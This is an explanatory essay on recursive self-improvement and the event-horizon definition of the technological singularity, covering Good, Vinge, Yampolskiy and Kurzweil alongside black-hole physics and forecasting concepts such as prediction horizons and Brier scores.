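# Is recursive self-improvement unpredictable beyond a horizon? The event-horizon definition of the singularity

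## Recursive self-improvement, singularities and event horizons

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each gain helps to produce the next. Futurists and some AI researchers expect this process to bring a turning point they call the technological singularity, though they disagree about what the term means. In one well-known definition, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized in a 1993 essay, the singularity is the point beyond which nobody can foresee the future. Writers who use this definition compare that point to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary around the region from which no signal can reach an outside observer.

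### Good's argument

Most later discussion starts from an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The fuller version of the passage, on the reading site Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

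An intelligence explosion needs more than one round of design, which Good did not spell out. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. For the chain to start, the first machine has to design something better than itself, not just something better than people would have designed. The usual argument that it can is that people built the first machine, so a designer who surpasses all people should be able to build a better one. That sounds plausible for the first step, but it gives less support for the later ones. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but it also has a better machine to beat, and nothing in Good's premises guarantees that skill grows faster than difficulty.

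How far self-improvement goes depends on the size of each gain. If every machine is 10% more capable than the one before, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still improves on its parent, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original. Equally important is the time needed to go once round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. At a year each, fifty generations take fifty years, which is slow by the standards of the software industry. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all fifty take less than two years. Good's argument establishes neither the size of the gains nor the generation time, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

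For this reason it helps to distinguish recursive self-improvement from its most dramatic result, an intelligence explosion. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover cases where people do anywhere from nearly all of the work to none of it, where the AI rewrites its own files or builds a new system, and where the gains explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process leads to rapidly rising capability.

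In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement was already under way in late 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, proposed a measure of how much AI research AI itself performs. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story of September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%, while no part of the measured work ran fully autonomously. The story put the share Claude led in March at 1%, and a Chinese technology site, IT之家, put it at under 1% in February in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them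 out, and a separate Claude model graded each on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the top of that scale, where an AI develops its successor entirely on its own, and in that sense it had not begun. The company's own models did the grading, which is a reason for some caution. More importantly, the estimate covers who does the work, not how much better the next model is or how much sooner it arrives, which are the two questions Good's argument left open.

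### A point of infinity, the centre of a black hole, and its edge

Talk of a "singularity" runs together three things that mathematicians and physicists keep apart.

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity or stops being defined. The fraction 1/x has one at x = 0, and a growth curve can have one at a particular date. Suppose that capability is 1 sixteen years before the date, 2 eight years before, 4 four years before, and keeps doubling each time the remaining wait halves. The curve then passes every finite level before the date arrives. Some equations for growth that feeds on itself have this shape. The curve is predictable until the date, since anyone who trusts the formula can calculate the date and the level at every earlier moment. The formula fails only at the date itself, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes real capability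 would get that far. People usually expect the model to stop fitting earlier, because of some limit that it leaves out.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and it breaks down at the centre of a black hole. For the simplest black hole, which neither spins nor carries electric charge, one standard measure of curvature is $12r_s^2/r^6$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $r_s$ is the radius of the event horizon. As $r$ shrinks to zero, the curvature grows without bound and the theory can no longer be used to make predictions. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete there, and few think the curvature is really infinite.

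The event horizon lies further out, at $r = r_s$, which is about three kilometres from the centre for a black hole with the mass of the Sun. The same formula gives a curvature there of $12/r_s^4$, which is finite and is smaller for larger black holes. The horizon's distinguishing feature is that no signal from inside it, including light, ever gets out. The event-horizon definition of the singularity therefore uses the name of the black hole's centre for something that resembles its horizon.

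Physicists once confused the horizon with the singularity. Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of Einstein's equations in 1916, and in the form that became standard one term has $1 - r_s/r$ as its denominator. That denominator is zero at the horizon, so the solution contains an infinity there as well as at the centre, and for decades many physicists thought something drastic happened to space itself at the horizon. The infinity at the horizon came from the coordinates, the numbers that label places and times. Longitude fails in the same way at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet and longitude has no value, although the surface there is ordinary. Schwarzschild's time coordinate suits clocks far from the hole, and on those clocks a falling object takes forever to reach the horizon. Georges Lemaître found in the early 1930s that the infinity at the horizon vanishes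 in better-chosen coordinates, but no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre. In 1958, David Finkelstein described the horizon as a membrane that lets things through in only one direction.

Three facts about event horizons bear on any attempt to use one as an analogy.

A traveller who crosses an event horizon notices nothing special, and no instrument on board would register the moment. (Near a small black hole, the difference in pull between head and feet would kill the traveller before the crossing, but at the horizon of a large enough hole this difference is too small to do harm.) A distant observer sees the traveller's light redden and dim but never sees the crossing. The horizon is defined by who can receive signals from whom, not by any local feature of the place where it lies.

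The position of an event horizon depends on the whole future of spacetime, because the horizon is defined as the boundary of the region from which light will never escape. When a hollow shell of matter collapses into a black hole, the horizon forms at the center and spreads outward through empty space before the shell arrives. Someone near the center may already be inside the horizon, and no local measurement could reveal it. Locating the horizon exactly requires knowing what will fall in later, including matter that is still far away.

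Outsiders can still measure the hole's mass, charge and spin, because all three affect the gravitational and electric fields outside it. Astronomers have found the mass of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, about four million Suns, by tracking the stars that orbit it. According to general relativity, those three numbers are all that an outsider can learn about a black hole that has settled down, but they are enough to predict how it will pull on anything that comes near.

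### From von Neumann's remark to the present uses

The use of the word "singularity" for technological change comes from *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) about his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on "as we know them". This usage did not come from black holes, a name that physicists adopted only in the late 1960s.

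Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, though it contains little. The wording is Ulam's, not von Neumann's. It is about technology in general and doesn't mention machine intelligence or foresight. The claim that life could not continue in its familiar form is about how much will change, and people can sometimes foresee a great change in detail. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every number. That meaning would suit the event-horizon definition rather well, and both men would have known it, but we can't tell from a single sentence whether either intended it.

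Ulam also describes von Neumann as a forecaster who knew an enormous amount of history and extended it into the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, and it fails at singularities. Ulam judged most of von Neumann's guesses about political events before the Second World War, and about military events during it, "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but it did not.

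The word "singularity" now has several meanings. An article on the forum LessWrong repeats the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of them into three schools. The school of accelerating change, which the article associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that information technology improves exponentially and that one can project the curves forward. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. The event-horizon school, which is Vinge's, mainly holds that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than theirs will bring about. The intelligence-explosion school follows Good and makes the causal claim that an intelligence which improves itself gets better at improving itself. The first two schools are in tension, because Kurzweil's date depends on the future being foreseeable along at least a few curves. Good's claim leaves open whether the feedback loop would run regularly or erratically.

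Technical writers also use the word in a stricter sense. Ord uses "singularity" to mean only that a model's curve goes to infinity at a definite time. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that, strictly speaking, only hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, produces a singularity. They add that people commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, meaning a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. Someone can therefore expect "the singularity" in one of these senses and reject it in all the others.

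### What there is to predict

To say that nobody can foresee the future past some point leaves open which features of the future are meant. For self-improving AI there are at least five candidates:

- single moves, such as the next change an AI system will make to the code that trains its successor
- outcomes, such as whether the successor will turn out better at research, whatever changes got it there
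- dates, such as the year in which AI first does all the research at some company
- growth rates, or how fast capability rises along the way
- final limits, or where capability levels off, if it does

It is possible to fail at one of these and still succeed at the others. For example, nobody can say which atom in a gram of radium will decay next, and according to quantum mechanics no better instrument would help. Physicists can still predict the rate of decay, the date by which half the gram will be gone (about 1,600 years from now), and the end state, which is lead.

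Radium is a limited analogy for AI development. A gram holds more than a billion trillion atoms, which decay independently, so their random variations average out. AI development happens only once, and a single discovery might change its pace. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the trajectory of automated AI research, and warns that extreme scenarios of an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. But CSET partly blames patchy, voluntary disclosure by companies, and expects better indicators to give a significantly clearer picture. More data can reduce that kind of uncertainty, but would not let anyone see past an event horizon.

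Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite natural systems, some kind of friction usually slows growth long before it reaches a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. They also say that nobody yet knows where this would happen for AI that automates AI research. So we can be fairly confident that growth has a limit but have very little idea how high it is. Ord points out that it could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

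A prediction can be a probability rather than a certainty, and most useful predictions are. Good, for example, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online record of AI forecasts, counts this as incorrect, which is a little harsh. If Good meant 60%, he also gave a 40% chance to what happened, and one case cannot show whether 60% was a sensible number. A long run of cases can, because about six in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 60% should occur.

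Forecasters also score each prediction separately and then average the scores. The most common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 95% scores 0.90. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is a natural baseline for questions with two possible answers.

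"Unforeseeable" can be defined precisely by comparison with a baseline. A prediction horizon is the time beyond which a given forecaster does no better than a stated baseline on a given question. It can differ between forecasters and between questions. The same forecaster might have a horizon of a few minutes for the next line of code an AI system will write and several years for the amount of electricity its data centre will use.

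## Vinge's argument that no one can foresee what a smarter mind will do

Vernor Vinge, who taught computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first encountered the difficulty of foreseeing a smarter mind through his writing. According to the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), he tried in the 1960s to sell a story about a super-intelligent human to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, who rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The blog takes Campbell to mean that people lack the intellectual tools to understand someone with superhuman intelligence. If so, they couldn't understand a society of such people either.

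Authors can cheat by spending a month on a plan that the character thinks of in a second, and by deciding in advance that the plan will work. This lets them portray someone who thinks fast, but it doesn't let them write an idea they were unable to have. Classics of Science Fiction's *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) disputes Campbell's verdict, arguing that the genre has a long history of attempting superhuman characters, and that a dog that can't comprehend reading may still understand a lot about people. The history is weak evidence, because Campbell could reply that all those attempts failed. The dog example is a better objection, because it shows that one can know something about a mind without being able to follow its thoughts.

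Vinge turned the writer's problem into a general claim in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes his claim that history would then reach a transition as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He expected what came after it to be "far beyond our understanding".

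So Vinge's original image was the centre of the black hole, not the horizon. Others have since used the horizon in yet another sense. The 2026 paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", and it takes the phrase to mean a point of no return. What happens after a point of no return can be quite predictable. Someone who has jumped off a diving board can't turn back, but it is easy to predict that they will land in the water.

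Vinge was sure that the transition would come. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that he was less certain of the technical process behind it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Just as someone can know that a stranger will arrive on the noon train without knowing what he will do in town, Vinge could confidently forecast the transition while denying that anyone could see past it.

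### The 1993 essay

The fuller case came ten years later, when Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
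- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous few decades. He admitted that this might mislead him, because a minority of researchers thought that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 could be ten billion times weaker than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before any superhuman intelligence emerged.

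Only the first route is AI in the usual sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route. He cared more about the result, which he later described in an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke as beings smarter than humans in every way that people think of humans as smart and creative. His argument against foresight therefore does not depend on recursive self-improvement, because a single superhuman mind that never built a successor would be enough. In the essay, Vinge uses recursive self-improvement as a reason to expect faster progress, which he thought could well include building even smarter minds at ever shorter intervals.

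Vinge drew a comparison with the evolution of animals. An animal species often adapts no faster than natural selection allows, because the only test of a change is whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can imagine what would happen if they tried something, and Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines would run such simulations much faster still, and he concluded that the new regime would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

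Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new ...", as he put it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version published in the *Whole Earth Review*. That version doesn't mention black holes or event horizons. It describes the limit of foresight as "an opaque wall across the future", which Vinge thought writers of realistic science fiction had been the first to feel. They could once set galactic empires safely millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds had taken over.

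The remark about old models deserves to be taken seriously because all the regularities that forecasters use in economics, politics and the history of technology come from a world in which human brains did the thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this the core of the event-horizon school in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. He wrote that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that all social and technological progress came from them. If something else starts to do the inventing, forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from, and even a model with an excellent record could fail. Vinge accepted that this applied to him too, writing that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the event, or a day or two.

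The comparison with animals is about speed, not understanding. Vinge recognized this and distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say exactly what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly expected the answer to be no.

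The analogy with animals supports Vinge's argument less than people usually think. The programmer Hal Finney considered a version in which posthumans are to us as we are to insects. Insects understand nothing, as Finney (1998) conceded, but they have a crude model of the world that works on humans to some extent. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from us. By the same analogy, we might predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to us, while missing nearly everything those minds think about.

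### The argument in steps

Vinge never set out his reasoning formally. He called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" in one passage and used the same phrase for the intellectual runaway in another. The steps below separate the claims about speed from the claims about understanding. The fifth step comes from Yudkowsky's account of the event-horizon school.

1. Technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than any human.
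2. These minds will drive progress much faster than people can, partly by creating still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals. (Speed)
3. Developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, will therefore probably come within a century, and the change may begin very abruptly. (Speed)
4. Some of the new minds will differ from ours in kind, as ours differ from a dog's. (Understanding)
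5. To know what a mind will do, you have to be at least as intelligent as it is. (Understanding)
6. What the new minds do will determine the course of events.
7. So nobody with a human mind can foresee the course of events once such minds exist.

The conclusion follows from 1, 5 and 6 and doesn't depend on the claims about speed. If superhuman minds took a century to change anything, people still couldn't foresee what they would do, though there would be time to watch and adjust. If the minds were faster than ours but not different in kind, the barrier would be more practical. You could in principle work out what a faster copy of yourself would decide by thinking it through. But a copy running at a million times your speed does in a day what would take you about 2,700 years, so you would finish your prediction long after it had decided.

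Vinge's argument depends mostly on the claim that predicting what a mind will do takes equal intelligence. Yudkowsky illustrated this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If an ordinary club player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, the player could make those moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. Club players can't play that well, so they can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

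The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since turned this into a general proof by contradiction. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. This would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The reasoning is sound if the conclusion is only that a weaker player can't predict every move in every position. Such a player may still predict many of them, and even a beginner can often see that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken. A club player could guess half of Deep Blue's moves correctly and still lose to Kasparov, because those might be the easy moves and Kasparov would win on the others. Yampolskiy accepts this limit. He says that his result concerns precise and consistent prediction of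 specific actions, and that it allows statistical predictions that are better than random. The strong claim, in Yudkowsky's wording, is that the future is "absolutely unpredictable". To support it, one would also have to show that people who can't foresee the moves can't foresee anything else. That is doubtful even in chess, where the club player can safely predict that Deep Blue will win.

It would be unfair to hold Vinge to the chess argument, which doesn't appear in his 1993 essay. The essay mentions chess only to suggest tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and Yudkowsky was describing a school he did not himself belong to. But Vinge did hold the argument's conclusion at times. According to Elon University's biography of him, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that the reason for the word "singularity" is that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

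### What Vinge said under questioning

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea so that it would be properly examined, and thirteen did, he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Vinge noticed that the criticism had shifted. People used to tell him that machines could never equal human minds, but these critics mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

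Vinge began by saying that his singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite, and that the greatest weakness of the name was that it sounded as if something did. He had borrowed the word from general relativity, where he took it to mean a point at which a simple model stops working and "some more complicated description is necessary". This is a much weaker claim than that nobody can foresee anything past that point, since if a more complicated description is necessary, one presumably exists and people might find it. Yet in the same reply he said that he had also wanted the word to convey a "wall" or "prediction horizon".

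He then reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists, progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than it used to be. Neither point concerns how fast progress would be. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought up the near-vertical rise in progress that people associate with the singularity, Vinge called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he supported it with the comparison between natural selection, human thought and faster machines he had used in 1993.

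Vinge distinguished a mild form of his claim about understanding from a strong one. In the mild form, which he thought "still very credible", progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and less knowable. In the strong form, superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson had argued against the strong form that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he did "not have any killer argument to counter this". He offered only points that gave him an intuition against Hanson's argument, and he acknowledged that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

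In practice Vinge had never acted as if the strong claim were true. The 1993 essay describes strongly superhuman beings that copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate much faster than speech allows. In his replies he recalled suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable, and he agreed that the physicist Michael Nielsen had found counterexamples. In a later message to the list, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, insisted that his two points left the form of the post-human world completely open. He enjoyed speculating about it, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so, and he ranked several kinds of takeoff by likelihood. When Hanson complained that many smart people had stopped thinking past a certain point because of the word "unknowable", Vinge answered that if the transition was slow, speculating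 about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

Hanson (1998), in a post also titled *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson went slightly too far, because Vinge had said that he still supported the strong claim even though he lacked a decisive argument for it. That position is uncomfortable but consistent. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, Brand reports that Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that the other side of it is unknowable.

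### A superhuman with a human-sized self

In 1998, Vinge conceded that people might partly understand one kind of superhuman mind. The self-aware part of a person is probably a very small part of what goes on in that person's head. Solutions and hunches come from processes that people cannot observe in themselves. Vinge suggested that a superhuman might be built the same way on a far larger scale, coordinating vast amounts of information outside its top-level consciousness. It would seem "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'".

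He explained it with an idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of many simpler agents. A superhuman mind would be a far more complicated society than ours. One agent at the top might still make decisions based on what the others send up, and that agent might not be much deeper than a human, even though the whole society was more creative and competent than any person.

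This weakens the strong claim because the comparison with the dog no longer fits. A dog can't follow human reasons however patiently someone explains them. If the deciding part of a superhuman is roughly on our level, we could follow its reasons, including what it wanted, which options it saw, and why it preferred one. Single decisions would still surprise us, because we couldn't reproduce the processing that generated the options. But the superhuman would differ from us in how much it can take into account, and people already deal with differences of that sort.

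Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, thought large organizations were existing examples. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on more work than any human could do alone. Outsiders can't foresee every decision of a large aircraft maker, but they forecast its deliveries and profits every year with moderate success.

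Vinge offered this picture only as a possibility. His 1993 essay also contains a less comforting one, in which self-awareness grows and shrinks to suit the problem and there may be no stable self at the top whose reasons anyone could ask for. If strongly superhuman minds turn out like that, the concession gives no reassurance. But the strong claim requires that superhuman ability by itself imply thoughts beyond human comprehension, and the concession still shows that it doesn't.

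### What the strong and weak claims rule out

Some of Vinge's readers in 1998 understood the strong claim as a limit on imagination, not just prediction. People in 1798 could not have predicted how 1898 would turn out, and nobody calls that a singularity. According to a message in the thread *Re: The Singularity*, Vinge was worried that we could not imagine the possibilities at all. Another message, *Incomprehensible Minds*, concluded that studying the possible kinds of mind would be futile because it would miss the important concepts, which minds like ours cannot understand.

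On that reading, the strong claim rules out any useful forecast that depends on what superhuman minds do after they appear. For such questions, every human forecaster's prediction horizon ends on the day those minds arrive. This applies to their individual moves, the outcomes of those moves, how fast capability rises afterwards and where it stops. The claim also implies that humans could not make a complete and informative list of the possibilities, and that more data or a patient explanation would not help. It still allows forecasts of the arrival itself, which Vinge made, and of events that superhuman minds leave alone, such as the total solar eclipse due in August 2045.

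The weak claim rules out much less. If progress becomes "qualitatively less understandable", people will not follow it as well as they followed earlier advances, and they can't assume that trends from the human era will be as reliable as before. Vinge never said how much less understandable it would become, so the claim is compatible with a prediction horizon of a week on one question and thirty years on another. Someone who accepts only the weak claim can publish probabilities for the decade after superintelligence arrives and expect to beat a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. The strong claim implies that nobody could expect to do so on any question that the new minds decide.

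## Kurzweil's use of the event horizon and his forecasts beyond it

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for software that recognizes print and speech, makes the kind of forecast that Vinge's strong claim rules out. He also compares the singularity to an event horizon, but he thinks people can predict some of what happens beyond it, and he has published forecasts of that period with specific dates and quantities.

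Kurzweil makes the comparison in the *Epilogue* of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He writes that a black hole's event horizon is hard to see past, and that it is also "difficult to see beyond the event horizon of the historical Singularity" because of a gap in computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ calculations per second, and asks how anyone with such a brain could imagine what a civilization capable of $10^{60}$ will think and do in 2099. But he believes that people can still have "meaningful insights" into the singularity, just as physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

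Kevin Kelly took the image more strictly, writing on his site The Technium that once an object passes the horizon, "nothing whatever about its future can be known". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible, for two reasons. Black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which may carry information about the inside in coded form. Even without any signal, we can use our intelligence to infer what the inside is like.

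The first reason doesn't help much, because nobody has ever detected this radiation from a real black hole, let alone decoded it. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would glow at less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. The second reason is better. Physicists infer what happens inside a black hole from general relativity, which they have tested outside black holes. At the horizon of a large black hole the curvature is mild, so most of them see no reason for the theory to fail there. Their conclusions are only as reliable as the assumption that the same laws hold on both sides of the horizon. To reason about the singularity in this way, Kurzweil needs a law that holds both before and after it, which he thinks he has.

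### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns". Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, is one example. He traces the trend back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1880s and expects it to continue after transistors reach their physical limits.

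He had given a derivation in a published dialogue with the philosopher Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). Let $V$ be the computing power that a dollar buys and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that the more computing power there is, the faster knowledge accumulates:

$$V = aW, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = bV$$

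Together these give $dW/dt = abW$, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially. This puts more and more computing power to work on research, so the doubling time shrinks. The formula he prints for this second case is slightly wrong, because its exponent grows with the square of time when it should grow exponentially. He said the record showed the same pattern, with computing power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002.

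From this curve he calculated that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge exchanging text messages with a machine and a human couldn't tell which was which. He put the singularity at around 2045. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, defines it as the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He adds that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

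The figure of a billion seems to come from hardware prices. In the dialogue with More, Kurzweil put the world's spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year. If $1,000 buys the computing power of the human race, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. So 2045 is roughly when a smooth curve crosses a threshold Kurzweil chose. If he had chosen a million, the singularity would have come about ten years earlier, assuming annual doubling. He would probably not mind this objection, since he agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event and that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere.

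The sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity are harder to explain. In an online chat with Vinge, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Yudkowsky asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until the 2040s. Kurzweil replied that one machine passing the Turing test would not change history immediately. People would have to make many more such machines, the machines would have to develop into true superintelligences, and other technologies such as nanotechnology would have to mature. Kurzweil does expect machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he sees this recursive self-improvement as a continuation of the old trend, while Vinge expects it to end the old trends.

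### What he has kept and what has moved

Kurzweil repeated both dates in 2024. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still stood by his forecasts in September 2026.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks more plausible now than it did in 1999, when he first made it and many observers thought that no machine would ever pass the test. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By 2024, forecasts on the website Metaculus had at times been as early as 2026, and he joked that he was now technically in the "slow-timelines camp". He was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected the software of intelligence to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, region by region, but the language models that made his date plausible owe little to that work. This fits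 his view that the overall result can be predictable even when individual projects are not, though a single success could also be luck.

The stronger form of the law, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, has done less well. In 2005, Kurzweil said that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. In the 2024 book, he says that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book appeared. Eighteen annual doublings would have multiplied it by about 262,000. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time got longer. Kurzweil kept the date of 2045, which suggests that the date doesn't follow very closely from the curve.

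He has also pushed back his medical forecasts. He has long predicted "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying in 2024 that diligent people would reach it by 2029. Two years later he said 2032, as Gefen (2026) reports in *By 2032, we will defeat aging*.

The 2024 book also changes the emphasis of the definition, making the singularity the event in which people merge with AI and expand their intelligence millions of times over. Kurzweil still says he uses the word because our present intelligence cannot comprehend such a change, but he adds that we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt. In this book he traces the term to the centre of a black hole, not to its horizon, and concedes that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after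 the singularity. In November 2026, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, he again described AI as a way for humans to expand who they are, and said this expansion would be exponential.

### Why he expects no infinity

Kurzweil's first use of the event horizon was for a view he did not hold. More had distinguished between the singularity as a "wall", beyond which we can say nothing useful, and as a "surge", a very rapid but continuous change. Kurzweil took the wall to require infinite change at some date, which would make it as impenetrable as an event horizon, and he preferred the surge. (He also said that the density at the horizon is infinite, which he corrected in his reply to Kelly.)

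He knew that the choice between them was delicate, because the roboticist Hans Moravec had shown him in 1999 how easily his equations produce an infinity. Moravec objected to the assumption that computing power is merely proportional to knowledge. One discovery might halve the computation that a task needs, and another might double the number of circuits that fit on a chip. Independent advances like these multiply, so computing power should grow exponentially with knowledge:

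$$V = e^W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = -\frac{1}{t}$$

Here $t$ is negative before the critical date and zero on it, so the curve has a mathematical singularity on that date. Moravec noted that someone might mistake part of the curve for an exponential.

The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and that Kurzweil's was too pessimistic. But growth still becomes infinite under a much weaker assumption than Moravec's, that computing power grows as the square of knowledge. Kurzweil found that this happens in his own model if knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the resources spent on computers. He concluded that the difference between infinite and finite growth comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He found infinite growth difficult to imagine, so he assumed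 that the formulas stop short of it.

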